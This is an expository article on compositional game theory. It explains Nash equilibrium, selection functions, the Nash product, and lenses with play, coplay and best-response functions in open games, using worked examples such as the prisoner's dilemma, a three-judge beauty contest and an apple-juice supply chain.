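# Open games and compositional game theory as models of strategic agents

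## Game theory and the problem of building games from parts

Compositional game theory is a branch of game theory in which a modeller builds large games from smaller ones, much as a programmer builds a program from functions. Its basic object is the open game, a piece of a game that connects to other pieces through its inputs and outputs. The subject took shape in 2015 and 2016 and draws on theoretical computer science as much as on economics. It keeps the usual vocabulary of players, strategies and equilibria but broadens the definition of a game.

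### Players, strategies and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, who may be people, firms, animals or computer programs, and rules that determine what each player can observe and which moves they can then make. A strategy is a function that assigns a move to every observation a player might make. For a player who observes nothing before moving, a strategy is just a move. A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each player. It determines how the game goes, and the result gives each player a payoff, or utility, which is a real number that measures how good the result is for that player. Classical game theory defines a rational player as one who maximises this number. *Towards compositional game theory* (Hedges, 2016) states the further assumption that the rules of the game and the rationality of the players are common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them,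 everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker came up with the story about prison sentences to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists. Two suspects in separate cells can each cooperate with the other by keeping silent (C) or defect by informing (D). *Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016) uses the following payoffs, where the left number goes to the player who picks the row and the right number to the player who picks the column.

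| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row plays D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column plays C, Row gets 2 from C and 3 from D. If Column plays D, Row gets 0 from C and 1 from D. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any alternative, given what the others play. D is Row's best response to both of Column's moves, and game theorists call such a strategy dominant. The table is symmetric, so D is dominant for Column as well.

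A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile from which no single player gains by deviating alone. The profile (D,D) is an equilibrium because a player who switches to C drops from 1 to 0. At (C,C) either player can go from 2 to 3 by defecting, and at (C,D) or (D,C) the lone cooperator can go from 0 to 1, so none of these is an equilibrium. The only equilibrium therefore pays each player 1. Both players would get 2 if they moved together to (C,C), but the definition rules out only gains from one player's deviation, not from joint deviations.

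The best response relation holds between profiles σ and σ′ when each player's part of σ′ is optimal if the others play σ. In the prisoner's dilemma, it links every profile only to (D,D). An equilibrium is a fixed point of the relation, meaning a profile linked to itself. Ghani and colleagues use the whole relation because it also includes how players would respond at profiles that are not equilibria. They count an open game as a faithful copy of a classical one only if the equilibria and the best responses at other profiles both match.

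A game can have several equilibria, or none if the players can't randomise. Suppose two friends want to meet in New York and must each choose one of two places without talking. There is an equilibrium at each place, and game theory has no agreed way to predict which one they will reach. In a penalty shoot-out, the kicker wants to pick a different side from the goalkeeper, and the goalkeeper wants to pick the same side as the kicker. Whichever sides they pick, one of them would do better by switching, so the only equilibrium is for each to pick left or right with probability one half. Game theorists call a randomised plan a mixed strategy and a plan without randomness a pure strategy. Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies.

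### Normal form and extensive form

The table above is a game in normal form. A normal form consists of a strategy set for each of the n players, X₁, …, Xₙ, and a function q: X₁ × … × Xₙ → ℝⁿ that maps each strategy profile to n payoffs, one per player. It does not include the order in which the players move.

The extensive form represents a game as a tree in which each branching point belongs to a player, each branch is a move and each endpoint carries the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, Row moves at the root, Column moves at the end of each of Row's two branches, and the four endpoints hold the four entries of the payoff table. To represent the moves as simultaneous, the modeller groups Column's two branching points into an information set, which means that Column cannot tell them apart.

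Removing that grouping produces a different game. Column now sees Row's move and has four strategies instead of two: always cooperate, always defect, copy Row, or do the opposite of Row. Both players still defect. By defecting, Column gets 3 rather than 2 if Row cooperated, and 1 rather than 0 if Row defected. Row can predict this, so Row defects at the start.

Both forms describe the entire game at once, which quickly becomes unwieldy. If players take one turn each, choosing between two moves after seeing all the earlier ones, then three players have 128 strategy profiles, four have 32,768, and five have more than two billion. The tree is far smaller, with 32 endpoints for five players, but a modeller who inserts a new player near the root has to redraw everything that follows. Neither form has a way to record that part of the game is, say, an auction somebody has already analysed.

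### Compositionality and why games resist it

Compositionality is the principle that one can build a system by joining smaller systems, and that the behaviour of the whole depends only on the behaviour of the parts and how they fit together. Software is the standard example. Programmers combine instructions into blocks, blocks into functions and functions into modules. Someone who uses a sorting function needs to know that it takes a list and returns it in order, but can ignore the instructions inside. That outside description is the function's interface. Hedges suspects that interfaces and compositionality are the same thing, namely the ability to work with an object after deliberately forgetting how it was made. Interfaces are useful in large systems because an interface stays about the same size whether the code behind it is ten lines or ten million.

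Hedges thinks that compositionality lets teams maintain enormous programs, and that game theory's lack of it is why nobody works with game-theoretic models on a comparable scale. The argument rests on an analogy with software, and Hedges knew of no earlier literature that came close to identifying this lack as a problem for game theory.

There are good reasons to expect games to be hard to build from parts. A single agent who chose both prisoners' moves and valued the sum of their payoffs would pick (C,C), worth 4, over (D,D), worth 2. Any other measure that rises with each player's payoff would also rank (C,C), with payoffs (2,2), above (D,D), with payoffs (1,1). Yet two separate maximisers end up at (D,D). A pair of maximisers is therefore not, in general, a maximiser, and a theory whose only components are maximisers has no component that could represent the pair. Repetition causes another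 problem. If the prisoners play endlessly, cooperation can become an equilibrium because a defector has future punishment to fear, although each round alone is the game in the table. Ghani and colleagues call such cases emergent effects, and they describe the existence of any compositional model of games as "somewhat surprising".

An even simpler obstacle is that part of a game is not itself a game. If we remove Column from the table, Row still has the moves C and D, but no payoffs and so no best response. What is rational for Row depends on its environment, so the solution is to describe each part by how it would respond in every environment it might meet. The behaviour that seemed surprising in the compound is then already included in the description of each part, under the environment that contains the other parts. Taken literally, this would be unworkable, because the environment could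 be any other game. Ghani and colleagues therefore reduce the environment to a "context", which contains only what has happened so far and a function from the part's possible outcomes to the resulting payoffs.

Computer scientists already had games that compose. In game semantics, a method for giving meaning to programs and proofs, a play is an exchange between a system and its environment. *The game semantics of game theory* (2019) traces both game theory and game semantics to Ernst Zermelo's work on backward induction, after which they developed almost without contact. Ghani and colleagues observe that game semantics covers only two players with exactly opposed interests, which removes much of what makes economic games difficult.

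### Boxes and wires

The mathematics of composition can be presented in pictures that require no prior knowledge. A box represents a process, with its input wire entering on the left and its output wire leaving on the right. Each wire is labelled with the kind of thing that travels along it. A box f with input X and output Y is written f: X → Y.

There are two ways to join boxes. If the output wire of f has the same label as the input wire of g, the boxes join end to end, and the result is g ∘ f, "g after f". Any two boxes also fit side by side, one above the other with no connection between them, and the result is f ⊗ f′. A few rules keep the drawings unambiguous. A plain wire counts as a box that does nothing. In a row of three boxes it makes no difference which joint one makes first. Four boxes in a square give the same result whether one first builds the two rows and stacks them or first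 builds the two columns and connects them, which in symbols is

(g ∘ f) ⊗ (g′ ∘ f′) = (g ⊗ g′) ∘ (f ⊗ f′).

Wires may also cross, and crossing the same two wires again undoes the first crossing. Mathematicians call a collection of boxes and wires that obeys these rules a symmetric monoidal category, and they call the drawings string diagrams. A box with no loose wires is a closed system.

In a diagram of a game, boxes joined end to end represent moves made in sequence, and boxes joined side by side represent simultaneous moves. In an example from Ghani and colleagues, a monopolist sets a price for tyres, and two rival car makers see the price and then simultaneously decide how much to produce. The diagram has one box for the monopolist, followed by two boxes side by side for the car makers, then a box that computes everybody's profit. Because the players choose with later profits in mind,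 the diagram also needs wires that run from right to left and bring payoffs back to the players, which ordinary string diagrams lack. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) describes these backward wires as counterfactual reasoning that flows from the future to the present. Drawing the diagram is easier than specifying what its boxes mean, because each box must come with an account of which strategies are rational inside it, and the account for a compound must follow from the accounts for its parts.

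### Where the idea came from

One of the two lines of work behind open games began in mathematical logic. In *Selection functions, bar recursion and backward induction*, Escardó and Oliva (2010) showed that bar recursion, a technique from proof theory, generalises backward induction, the method of solving a game from its last move back to its first. They described the goal at each move by a quantifier, a rule that takes the consequences of the available moves and returns the outcome to aim for. A selection function takes the same consequences and returns a move that achieves that outcome. Combining the selection functions for all the moves gives an optimal strategy for the whole game. Their games were sequential, and *A generalisation of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals* (2013) extended the approach to players who move simultaneously.

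The other line of work treated games as computations. *A semantical approach to equilibria and rationality* (Pavlovic, 2009) models a game as a process that takes the players' moves and the current position and returns payoffs and a new position. Each player supplies a response relation, a rule for reacting to the others' moves, and an equilibrium is a fixed point of all these rules together. If the rule is "maximise your payoff", the fixed points are the Nash equilibria. Other rules give other concepts, including the evolutionarily stable strategies of biology. Under a rule that Pavlovic devised, each player considers how the opponent would retaliate. This keeps cooperation as a candidate strategy in the prisoner's dilemma, but only if both players reason this way. Pavlovic proposed a research programme of "abstract game theory" along these lines, and Hedges places his own thesis within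 it.

Ghani and colleagues judged that selection functions gave a theory of equilibrium relative to an environment but composed only weakly, while the work on processes had led to a compositional treatment of how play unfolds that left out the equilibria. Hedges combined the two during two weeks in Mannheim in February 2015. He worked largely by testing candidate definitions as Haskell programs, and he had working code before he wrote the definitions down as mathematics. In his 2016 thesis, he admits that he still struggles to understand some of them intuitively. The first version of his paper with Neil Ghani, Viktor Winschel and Philipp Zahn also appeared in 2016, and the paper was published at a conference on logic in computer science in 2018.

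The four hoped that later work would apply their approach to economics, in particular to models too large for the standard tools. Their theorems cover any number of players, moving simultaneously or in turn, but the worked examples have only two or three players, and all the strategies are pure. The paper lists repeated games, randomised strategies and private information as future work.

Open games are general enough that they need not have numerical payoffs or players who maximise, but Hedges warns that any result that assumes these may be lost. Dominance, which quickly solves the prisoner's dilemma, has no general definition for open games. In the lecture *Compositional game theory*, Hedges (2018) listed several problems with game theory: experiments contradict equilibrium predictions, equilibria can be very hard to compute, no accepted theory explains how players arrive at one, and ordinary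 games do not compose. Open games directly address the last problem but do not help with the older ones.

Even supporters may disagree about how much the compositional approach adds. *Composing games into complex institutions* (2021), which applies the approach to institutional design, grants that it overcomes no formal limitation of classical game theory, broadly understood, and calls it "a representational advance". On that view, the benefit has to be that it makes games easier to build, check and alter.

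This raises a mathematical question and a practical one. The mathematical question is which features of a game, and which kinds of equilibrium, one can work out from the game's parts and how they join. The practical question is whether open games are useful for artificial intelligence. AI researchers want to know what a system's situation gives it reason to do, and they already have classical games and causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of the causal links between decisions, chance events and payoffs. To be useful, an open game would have to make this analysis easier or show something that the other two do not.

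## Selection functions: players described by what they would choose

For a player who observes nothing before moving, the context is a function k: X → R, where X is the set of available moves, R is a set of outcomes, and k(x) is the outcome that move x would bring. The rules of the game and the other players' moves affect this player only through k. A selection function describes a player by giving, for every possible k, the moves the player would count as good.

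### One rule for every situation

In symbols, a selection function has the form

δ: (X → R) → P(X).

Here X → R stands for the set of all functions from X to R, and P(X) for the set of all subsets of X. δ is a higher-order function because its input is a function. Its output is a set because several moves can be equally good. It is called a multi-valued selection function to distinguish it from an older version that returns a single move.

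The standard example is argmax, which describes a player who maximises a number:

argmax(k) = {x : k(x) ≥ k(x′) for every x′ in X}.

Suppose a shopkeeper can set a low, medium or high price, and the resulting profits are 4, 7 and 7. Then argmax returns {medium, high}. If a new competitor changes the profits to 4, 3 and 2, argmax returns {low}. The shopkeeper's behaviour changes under the same selection function, which already specified the choice for the new profits.

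A payoff table contains only the contexts that can arise in one game. A selection function also covers contexts that never arise there, so a modeller can specify a player before deciding which game the player will join. Hedges sums this up as "to know an agent is to know her preferred moves in every context". Ghani (2025) writes in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory* that compositional models of games differ from others mainly in dealing with every utility function at once, rather than one at a time.

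R need not contain numbers. If the outcomes are "true" and "false", a selection function can pick a move that makes k true whenever there is one, a rule logicians call Hilbert's epsilon operator. Hedges also mentions a rule that picks a move whose outcome is the average value of k. If X is the interval from 0 to 1 and k is continuous, the mean value theorem guarantees that such a move exists.

### The Nash product

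A higher-order game represents each player by a selection function and the rules by an outcome function, which maps each combination of moves to an outcome. We find the equilibria of a two-player game by combining the players' selection functions.

Let s be the selection function of a player who moves in X, and t that of a player who moves in X′. Let f be the function that maps each pair of moves to a pair of outcomes, one per player. We write π₀ for the first entry of a pair and π₁ for the second. The Nash product s ⊗ t is defined by

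(x, x′) ∈ (s ⊗ t)(f) if and only if x ∈ s(π₀f(–, x′)) and x′ ∈ t(π₁f(x, –)).

The dash marks the move that varies, so the function π₀f(–, x′) gives the first player's outcome for each of their moves while the second player's move stays at x′. This function is therefore the first player's context, and the first condition requires x to be a good move in it. The second condition requires the same of x′ for the second player, with x held fixed.

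In the prisoner's dilemma, f is the payoff table and both selection functions are argmax. If Column plays D, for example, Row's context sends C to 0 and D to 1, so argmax returns {D}. Because D is dominant for both players, argmax returns {D} in their other contexts too. Only (D,D) satisfies both conditions, so

(argmax ⊗ argmax)(f) = {(D,D)}.

Ghani states the general result as the equation

Nash = argmax ⊗ argmax.

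The left side maps any two-player payoff function to its pure-strategy Nash equilibria. The right side gives the same set for every f, because x ∈ argmax(π₀f(–, x′)) means that x is a best response to x′. Game theory textbooks usually take Nash equilibrium as a basic definition, but Ghani's treatment derives it by combining two maximisers. Replacing either argmax with another selection function gives a corresponding equilibrium for a different kind of player, which Ghani and colleagues call a selection equilibrium. They also define best responses in the same way, and with argmax these agree with the classical ones even at profiles that are not equilibria.

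The product s ⊗ t is itself a selection function, whose moves and outcomes are pairs. We can therefore combine it with a third player's selection function, then a fourth's, and the grouping does not matter. In *Towards foundations of categorical cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021), the product accepts only combinations in which each player's move is independent of the others', since it is meant for players who cannot communicate. This rules out correlated random moves but no combination of pure strategies.

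### Players who do not maximise

Consider a player whose outcome is another player's move, and who wants to make the same move. Ghani and colleagues describe this player with the fixed-point rule

fix(k) = {x : x = k(x)}.

The opposite rule describes a player who wants to differ:

anti-fix(k) = {x : x ≠ k(x)}.

Let both players choose from {A, B}, and let each player's outcome be the other's move, so f(x, y) = (y, x). If the second player plays y, the first player's context is the constant function that sends both moves to y, so fix returns {y} and anti-fix returns the other move.

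When both players use fix, a pair (x, y) is an equilibrium if x = y, so the equilibria are (A,A) and (B,B), as when two friends try to meet in New York. When both use anti-fix, the equilibria are (A,B) and (B,A). This is an anti-coordination game, like two people in a corridor who need to step to different sides to pass each other.

If the first player uses fix and the second uses anti-fix, an equilibrium would need both x = y and y ≠ x. No pair satisfies both, so the product returns the empty set. This game is matching pennies. Each player reveals a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. The penalty shoot-out has the same structure. Ghani and colleagues show that all three games have the same best responses as the usual versions with payoffs of 0 and 1.

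The derivation uses no payoffs and no ranking of A over B. It works unchanged for ten meeting places, where two players who want to match have ten equilibria and two who want to differ have ninety. Assigning a payoff of 1 to success and 0 to failure gives the same equilibria. For these games, selection functions describe the players' aims more directly but predict nothing new.

### The beauty contest

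In 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared professional investors to entrants in a newspaper competition who try to pick the faces that other entrants will find prettiest. In *Higher-Order Game Theory*, Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015) turn this idea into a vote among three judges. Each judge votes for contestant A or B, and the majority decides. Judge 1 wants A to win. Judges 2 and 3 don't care who wins, but each wants to have voted for the winner.

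If the only outcomes are "A wins" and "B wins", no utility function on outcomes can describe judges 2 and 3. Judge 2, for example, considers a win for A good after voting for A and bad after voting for B. The classical remedy is to treat the full list of votes as the outcome and assign payoffs by hand. With three judges, this takes three payoffs for each of eight voting profiles, and with twenty judges there are more than a million profiles. The higher-order version of the game is just the list (argmax, fix, fix, majority), where argmax uses judge 1's ranking of A above B.

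A judge's context is one of three functions. If the other two judges both vote A, the winner is A however the judge votes, and fix returns {A}. If they both vote B, fix returns {B}. If they split, the judge's own vote decides, so k(x) = x and fix returns both moves. The table below covers all eight profiles, each written as the votes of judges 1, 2 and 3 in order.

| Votes | Winner | Judges whose vote is not a good move | Selection equilibrium | Quantifier equilibrium |
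|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | A | none | yes | yes |
| AAB | A | 3 | no | yes |
| ABA | A | 2 | no | yes |
| ABB | B | none | yes | yes |
| BAA | A | none | yes | yes |
| BAB | B | 1 and 2 | no | no |
| BBA | B | 1 and 3 | no | no |
| BBB | B | none | yes | yes |

The four selection equilibria are the profiles in which judges 2 and 3 agree. They are also the Nash equilibria of the table with hand-assigned payoffs.

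The last column shows why Hedges and colleagues describe players by good moves rather than good outcomes. Escardó and Oliva's earlier approach used quantifiers, which return outcomes, and a quantifier equilibrium requires only that each player regards the actual outcome as good. At AAB, A wins however judge 3 votes, so A is the only outcome that a good move could bring. Judge 3 therefore meets the quantifier condition despite voting for B. If all three judges want to vote for the winner, all eight profiles are quantifier equilibria, but only AAA and BBB are selection equilibria.

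Hedges and colleagues prove that every selection equilibrium is a quantifier equilibrium, and that the two concepts coincide when the selection functions are closed. A selection function is closed if, whenever two moves lead to the same outcome, it selects both or neither. Argmax is always closed, so the two concepts coincide in classical games. The fixed-point rule isn't closed, because it depends on the move as well as its outcome.

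A different weakness appears at BAA and BBB, where judge 1 votes for B despite preferring A. Judge 1's vote does not affect the outcome, so it counts as a best response. *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (2014) calls these two equilibria implausible. In a classical voting model, one would discard them because voting for B is a dominated strategy, since voting for A never leaves judge 1 worse off and sometimes helps. Dominance has no general definition for higher-order games, so this solution works only for players who maximise.

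A modeller must also decide what players do when they cannot achieve their goal. Suppose all three judges want to vote for the loser. When the other two votes split, a judge's own vote always wins, so anti-fix as defined above returns the empty set. The game then has no equilibria, because in a unanimous vote every judge would switch, and in a two-to-one vote the judges in the majority have no acceptable move. Yet Hedges and colleagues list six equilibria, one for each profile with a single dissenter. Their result requires a convention, which they state for the fixed-point rule, that a player who cannot reach the goal accepts every move. With finitely many moves, argmax needs no such convention because it returns every move when all the payoffs are equal.

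In the beauty contest, a modeller can change the judges' aims without changing the majority rule. A modeller can also keep the players' aims and change the rules. Hedges and colleagues use the example of a couple in which one partner prefers ballet and the other football, though both would rather be together than apart. Each partner's selection function first finds the moves that would bring the two together. If any of these lead to that partner's favourite event, it returns only those, and otherwise it returns all of them. If both simply go where they choose, there are two equilibria, one with both at the ballet and one with both at the football. If the couple agree that the football fan, after going to the match alone, will leave and join the ballet fan, only the outcome function changes. Going to the football together is then no longer an equilibrium, because the ballet fan can choose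 the ballet and know that the other will follow. Every remaining equilibrium ends with both at the ballet.

### Why maximisers are not enough

So far, non-maximising players have been convenient, but composition requires them because two maximisers do not combine into a maximiser. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who each maximise their own payoff do not maximise the sum, though they may maximise some less obvious ranking of payoff pairs.

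No such ranking exists. In the prisoner's dilemma the product selects (D,D), with payoffs (1,1), and rejects (C,C), with payoffs (2,2). Any ranking that the pair maximised would therefore have to place (1,1) above (2,2). Now take a game in which each player gets 2 for playing C and 1 for playing D, whatever the other does. (C,C) still gives (2,2) and (D,D) still gives (1,1), but the product now selects (C,C) and rejects (D,D), so the same ranking would have to place (2,2) above (1,1). These requirements contradict each other, so argmax ⊗ argmax does not maximise anything that depends only on the payoffs.

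It is still a selection function, however. A theory that admits all selection functions can therefore treat a pair of players as the same kind of component as a single player, which a theory restricted to argmax cannot do. Hedges regards this generalisation as necessary for compositionality. He also argues that it simplifies the theory by removing inessential facts about real numbers, and that it makes new models possible, such as the coordination games above.

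Because the game and its players are separate, a modeller can also give both moves to one player. Capucci and colleagues do this by replacing the two argmax players with a single agent who picks (C,C) for both prisoners, without changing the payoff table.

### Moves in sequence

The Nash product assumes that neither player sees the other's move. In 2010 Escardó and Oliva defined a different product for a second player who observes the first move. It uses single-valued selection functions, which return one move instead of a set. Let ε: (X → R) → X describe the first player, let δ: (Y → R) → Y describe the second, and let q: X × Y → R give the outcome of each pair of moves. Escardó and Oliva write their product with the same symbol ⊗, but writing it as ▷ avoids confusion with the Nash product. The calculation has three steps:

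b(x) = δ(y ↦ q(x, y))

a = ε(x ↦ q(x, b(x)))

(ε ▷ δ)(q) = (a, b(a)).

The arrow ↦ shows what a function does to its input. The three lines carry out backward induction. The first line finds the second player's reply b(x) to every possible first move x. The second finds the first player's move, given that the second player will reply this way. The third gives the resulting play.

For example, suppose one child cuts a cake and another chooses a piece. The first child can cut evenly or unevenly. An uneven cut leaves three quarters on the left and one quarter on the right. The second child takes the left or right piece, and the first child gets the other. The payoffs, in quarters of a cake with the cutter's share first, are as follows.

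| | Chooser takes left | Chooser takes right |
|---|---|---|
| Even cut | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Uneven cut | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

After an uneven cut, the chooser gets 3 from the left piece and 1 from the right, so b(uneven) = left. After an even cut, the pieces are equal, and a single-valued δ must pick one, say b(even) = left. The cutter's context is then the function that sends "uneven" to 1 and "even" to 2. The cutter therefore cuts evenly, and the product returns (even, left). The cutter could get 3 only if the chooser took the right piece after an uneven cut, and the chooser would take the left.

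The product ε ▷ δ is also a single-valued selection function, but on pairs of moves, so we can combine it with further players to solve longer games. If every player uses argmax, the strategies it computes are optimal after every possible earlier move, which is a stronger requirement than Nash equilibrium.

Ties are harmless in the cake example because the cutter gets half either way, but they can change the play of other games. Suppose the first player has two opening moves. One guarantees the first player 2, while the other leaves the second player indifferent between two replies, which give the first player 3 and 0. The first player's best opening depends on how the second breaks the tie, so backward induction can justify either one. A product of single-valued selection functions finds only one of these solutions. If we let selection functions return sets, the first player no longer has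 a single outcome to attach to the risky opening. Bolt, Hedges and Zahn (2018) study products of these set-valued functions in *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions* and find that they do not in general compute the equilibria that backward induction should give. Simultaneous games do need sets, however, because matching pennies has no pure equilibrium and the meeting game has two. Hedges therefore uses multi-valued selection functions for simultaneous games and single-valued ones for sequential games.

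Escardó and Oliva's product has another limitation that matters more for building games from parts. The first player's context, x ↦ q(x, b(x)), combines the second player's reply b with the outcome function q. The later part of the game supplies b, but the modeller has to supply q separately, and q must specify what the first player gets for every complete sequence of moves. Suppose the cutter auctions the pieces and keeps the money instead of letting the second child choose. The auction determines what the cutter earns, but the bidders' selection functions return only bids, so the modeller has to rewrite q for the entire game to convert cuts and bids into the cutter's earnings. Each additional move also adds an input to q, so the description grows with the game instead of hiding what happens inside it.

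To be a reusable component, the auction would have to include its own payoff rule, compute the seller's earnings and pass them back to whoever moved before it. A selection function has no output for those earnings. Ghani uses selection functions for games composed in parallel, and open games when one game has to follow another.

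## Lenses and the four parts of an open game

An auction that earns money for whoever moved before it needs a way to pass the earnings back, and a selection function has none. A lens does. For sets X, S, Y and R, a lens from (X,S) to (Y,R) is a pair of functions

v: X → Y

u: X × R → S.

The first function carries information forward from X to Y. The second takes the original element of X and a value passed back from R, and returns a value in S.

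Lenses come from programming, where v stands for "view" and u for "update". *Coherence for Lenses and Open Games* (Hedges, 2017) gives the example of a lens that reads the first of two integers and replaces it with a truth value. Given the pair (3, 7), v returns 3. If the replacement is "true", u returns (true, 7). The function u needs the original pair as an input because it could not otherwise recover the 7.

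Programmers usually require lenses to obey certain laws, for example that reading a value just written returns that value. Game theory needs lenses that obey no such laws, and Cezar Ionescu suggested calling them "outlaw lenses". Hedges had been redeveloping the theory of lenses under another name until the computer scientist Jeremy Gibbons recognised it.

### Composing two lenses

Suppose a farmer takes apples to a press, which makes a litre of juice from every 3 kilograms. A bottler fills two half-litre bottles from each litre and sells them. Money then travels the other way. The bottler keeps £1 per litre and pays the rest to the press, which keeps 50p per kilogram of apples and pays the rest to the farmer. The press and the bottler are both lenses:

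v₁(x) = x/3 and u₁(x, r) = r − x/2

v₂(y) = 2y and u₂(y, q) = 2yq − y.

Here x is kilograms of apples, y is litres of juice, q is the price of a bottle and r is what the bottler pays the press.

Suppose the farmer brings 30 kilograms and bottles sell for £3. The forward pass gives v₁(30) = 10 litres and then v₂(10) = 20 bottles. The backward pass starts with the bottler, who takes £60, keeps £10 and pays the press u₂(10, 3) = 50. The press keeps £15 of this and pays the farmer u₁(30, 50) = 35.

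The order matters because the bottler's payment depends on the 10 litres from the forward pass. In general, the composite lens is

v(x) = v₂(v₁(x))

u(x, q) = u₁(x, u₂(v₁(x), q)).

Both lines use the intermediate value v₁(x), so composing lenses takes more than plugging one function into the next. The CyberCat Institute's programming tutorial, *Build Your Own Open Games Engine Bootcamp*, places the backward pass "in the future", when all the players have moved and their payoffs are worked out.

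The chain rule of calculus has the same structure, and *Open games* (Hedges, 2020) introduces the two together. For functions f and g, let v₁ = f with u₁(x, r) = r·f′(x), and let v₂ = g with u₂(y, q) = q·g′(y). The composite then has u(x, q) = q·g′(f(x))·f′(x), which is q times the derivative of g ∘ f at x. Finding this derivative requires calculating f(x) on the way forward and using it on the way back.

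### The four parts

The press and the bottler follow fixed rules, but an open game adds players who make choices. Ghani and colleagues define an open game G: (X,S) → (Y,R) as having four parts.

| Part | Form | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy profiles Σ | a set | nothing | the profiles available to the players |
| Play function P | Σ × X → Y | a profile and an observation | a move |
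| Coplay function C | Σ × X × R → S | a profile, an observation and a utility | a coutility |
| Best response function B | X × (Y → R) → relations on Σ | a context | the pairs (σ, σ′) in which σ′ is a best response to σ |

X contains what the players can observe before they move, and Y contains their moves. R contains the utilities those moves may bring. S contains the coutilities, the values the game passes back to whatever came before it.

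The definition places no conditions on the four parts, so it allows games with no sensible interpretation. For example, one could define every profile to be a best response to every other, whatever the payoffs. Modellers avoid this by starting from a few simple games and building everything else out of them.

### Coutility

Utility enters an open game from the right, as the result of its moves, and coutility leaves on the left to become utility for an earlier player. Ghani and colleagues explain the difference with the example of spending a bonus on champagne. If you go to the shop yourself, you pay and get the bottle. If you give the money to a friend who knows about champagne, what you get also depends on what your friend does. The friend is an open game that takes in your money, deals with the shops and hands back a bottle.

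Suppose you give your friend £50 to buy a bottle of wine. A wine merchant charges £45 for a bottle that is worth £60 to you. A supermarket charges £40 for a bottle that is worth £45 to you, and puts £5 of credit on your friend's loyalty card. Your friend gives you the bottle and the change, keeps any credit, and cares only about the credit.

The observation x is the sum of money your friend receives. A strategy σ assigns a shop to each possible sum, and P(σ, x) = σ(x) is the shop your friend visits. The utility is a pair (b, c), where b is the bottle's worth to you and c is the credit. The coutility is the bottle plus the change:

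C(σ, x, (b, c)) = b + x − price(σ(x)).

You get 60 + 50 − 45 = 65 if your friend goes to the merchant and 45 + 50 − 40 = 55 if your friend goes to the supermarket. The best response function B selects the supermarket because it gives the most credit, so you should expect 55. You would get 65 by going to the merchant yourself, so sending your friend makes sense only if the trip would cost you more than £10.

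Your friend's gain is £5 and your coutility is £55, and the two need not rise or fall together. The coplay function calculates what you would get under each strategy, including those your friend would never choose, so it also returns the 65 from the merchant. B separately determines which strategies are rational.

Coutility need not be a number; Ghani and colleagues point out that it could be a type of wine. *Compositional modelling of network games* (2020) explains that when two games are played in sequence, the later game receives the earlier one's moves as its observations, and its coutility becomes the earlier one's utility. Similarly, the coutility of an auction could be the seller's earnings.

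### The past and the future

A context for an open game is a pair (x, k). The state x ∈ X records the past, and the function k: Y → R describes the future by giving the utility that each possible move would bring. In the champagne example, x is £50, k(merchant) = (60, 0) and k(supermarket) = (45, 5). In *Morphisms of open games*, Hedges (2017) calls x the history and k the continuation, the programming term for the rest of a computation.

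The future has to be a function because a player must compare moves to choose well, including those they will not make. With only a single number, the farmer would know what 30 kilograms of apples would earn but not whether 15 or 45 would earn more.

Suppose the price of a bottle falls as the number of bottles rises, so that z bottles sell for 5 − z/10 pounds each. The farmer can bring 15, 30 or 45 kilograms.

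| Apples (kg) | Juice (litres) | Bottles | Price per bottle | Paid to the press | Paid to the farmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 10 | £4 | £35 | £27.50 |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | £3 | £50 | £35 |
| 45 | 15 | 30 | £2 | £45 | £22.50 |

At the right-hand end of the chain, the future is k(z) = 5 − z/10, a function from bottles to prices. Combining it with the bottler's lens gives

k′(y) = u₂(y, k(v₂(y))) = 9y − 0.4y²,

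which is a function from litres of juice to the money that the press receives. Doing the same with the press gives a function from kilograms of apples to the farmer's earnings, whose three values are in the last column. The farmer's best choice is 30 kilograms, and the last column is all the farmer needs to find it.

Composition depends on this step, because no best response function could list every game that might follow. Whether one bottler or a hundred firms come next, the future is a function from Y to R. B is defined for every such function, so a modeller can attach a new game on the right without changing the description of the old one. If the new game contains players, k is computed with their strategies held fixed, as in the Nash product.

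The past is simpler to model because an earlier game affects a later one only through the state x it produces. The model of the later game does not have to include a record of how the earlier players reached that state.

### One lens for each strategy profile

If we fix a strategy profile σ, the play function becomes a function from X to Y and the coplay function becomes a function from X × R to S, and together they form a lens. An open game is therefore a family of lenses, one for each strategy profile, plus a best response relation for each context. A friend who always receives exactly £50 has two strategies, one for each shop, and so two lenses.

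A context is also built from lenses. Let 1 be a set with one element. A lens from (1,1) to (X,S) has a forward function that picks an element of X and a backward function that does nothing, so it amounts to a state x. A lens from (Y,R) to (1,1) has a forward function that does nothing and a backward function from Y to R, so it amounts to a continuation k. The state attaches to the left end of the game and the continuation to the right end. The calculation of k′ for the press was an ordinary composition of lenses.

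The lenses describe what would happen under each profile, and B adds the players' reasons for choosing one. Separating the two makes calculations shorter, and Ghani and colleagues write that lenses hide details that would otherwise "severely pollute the presentation". Ghani simplifies the definition further by replacing the best response relation with the set of equilibria for each context. This set is enough to find equilibria, but it omits the best responses at profiles that are not equilibria. Newer versions of the theory also use parametrised lenses, which have an extra boundary for strategies.

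### Decisions, functions and counits

Ghani and colleagues build their games from three kinds of atomic piece. The only one that involves a choice is the decision, in which a single player observes an element of X and picks an element of Y. It has the type (X,1) → (Y,ℝ), and its four parts are

Σ = the set of all functions from X to Y

P(σ, x) = σ(x)

C(σ, x, r) = ∗

(σ, σ′) ∈ B(x, k) if and only if σ′(x) ∈ argmax k.

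The symbol ∗ is the single element of 1, so a decision passes nothing back. The old strategy σ does not appear in the condition for B because σ represents what the other players do, and there are no other players. The condition constrains σ′ only at the state x that occurs. If your friend receives £50, the condition allows any plan for £100. Replacing argmax with another selection function models a player who does not maximise.

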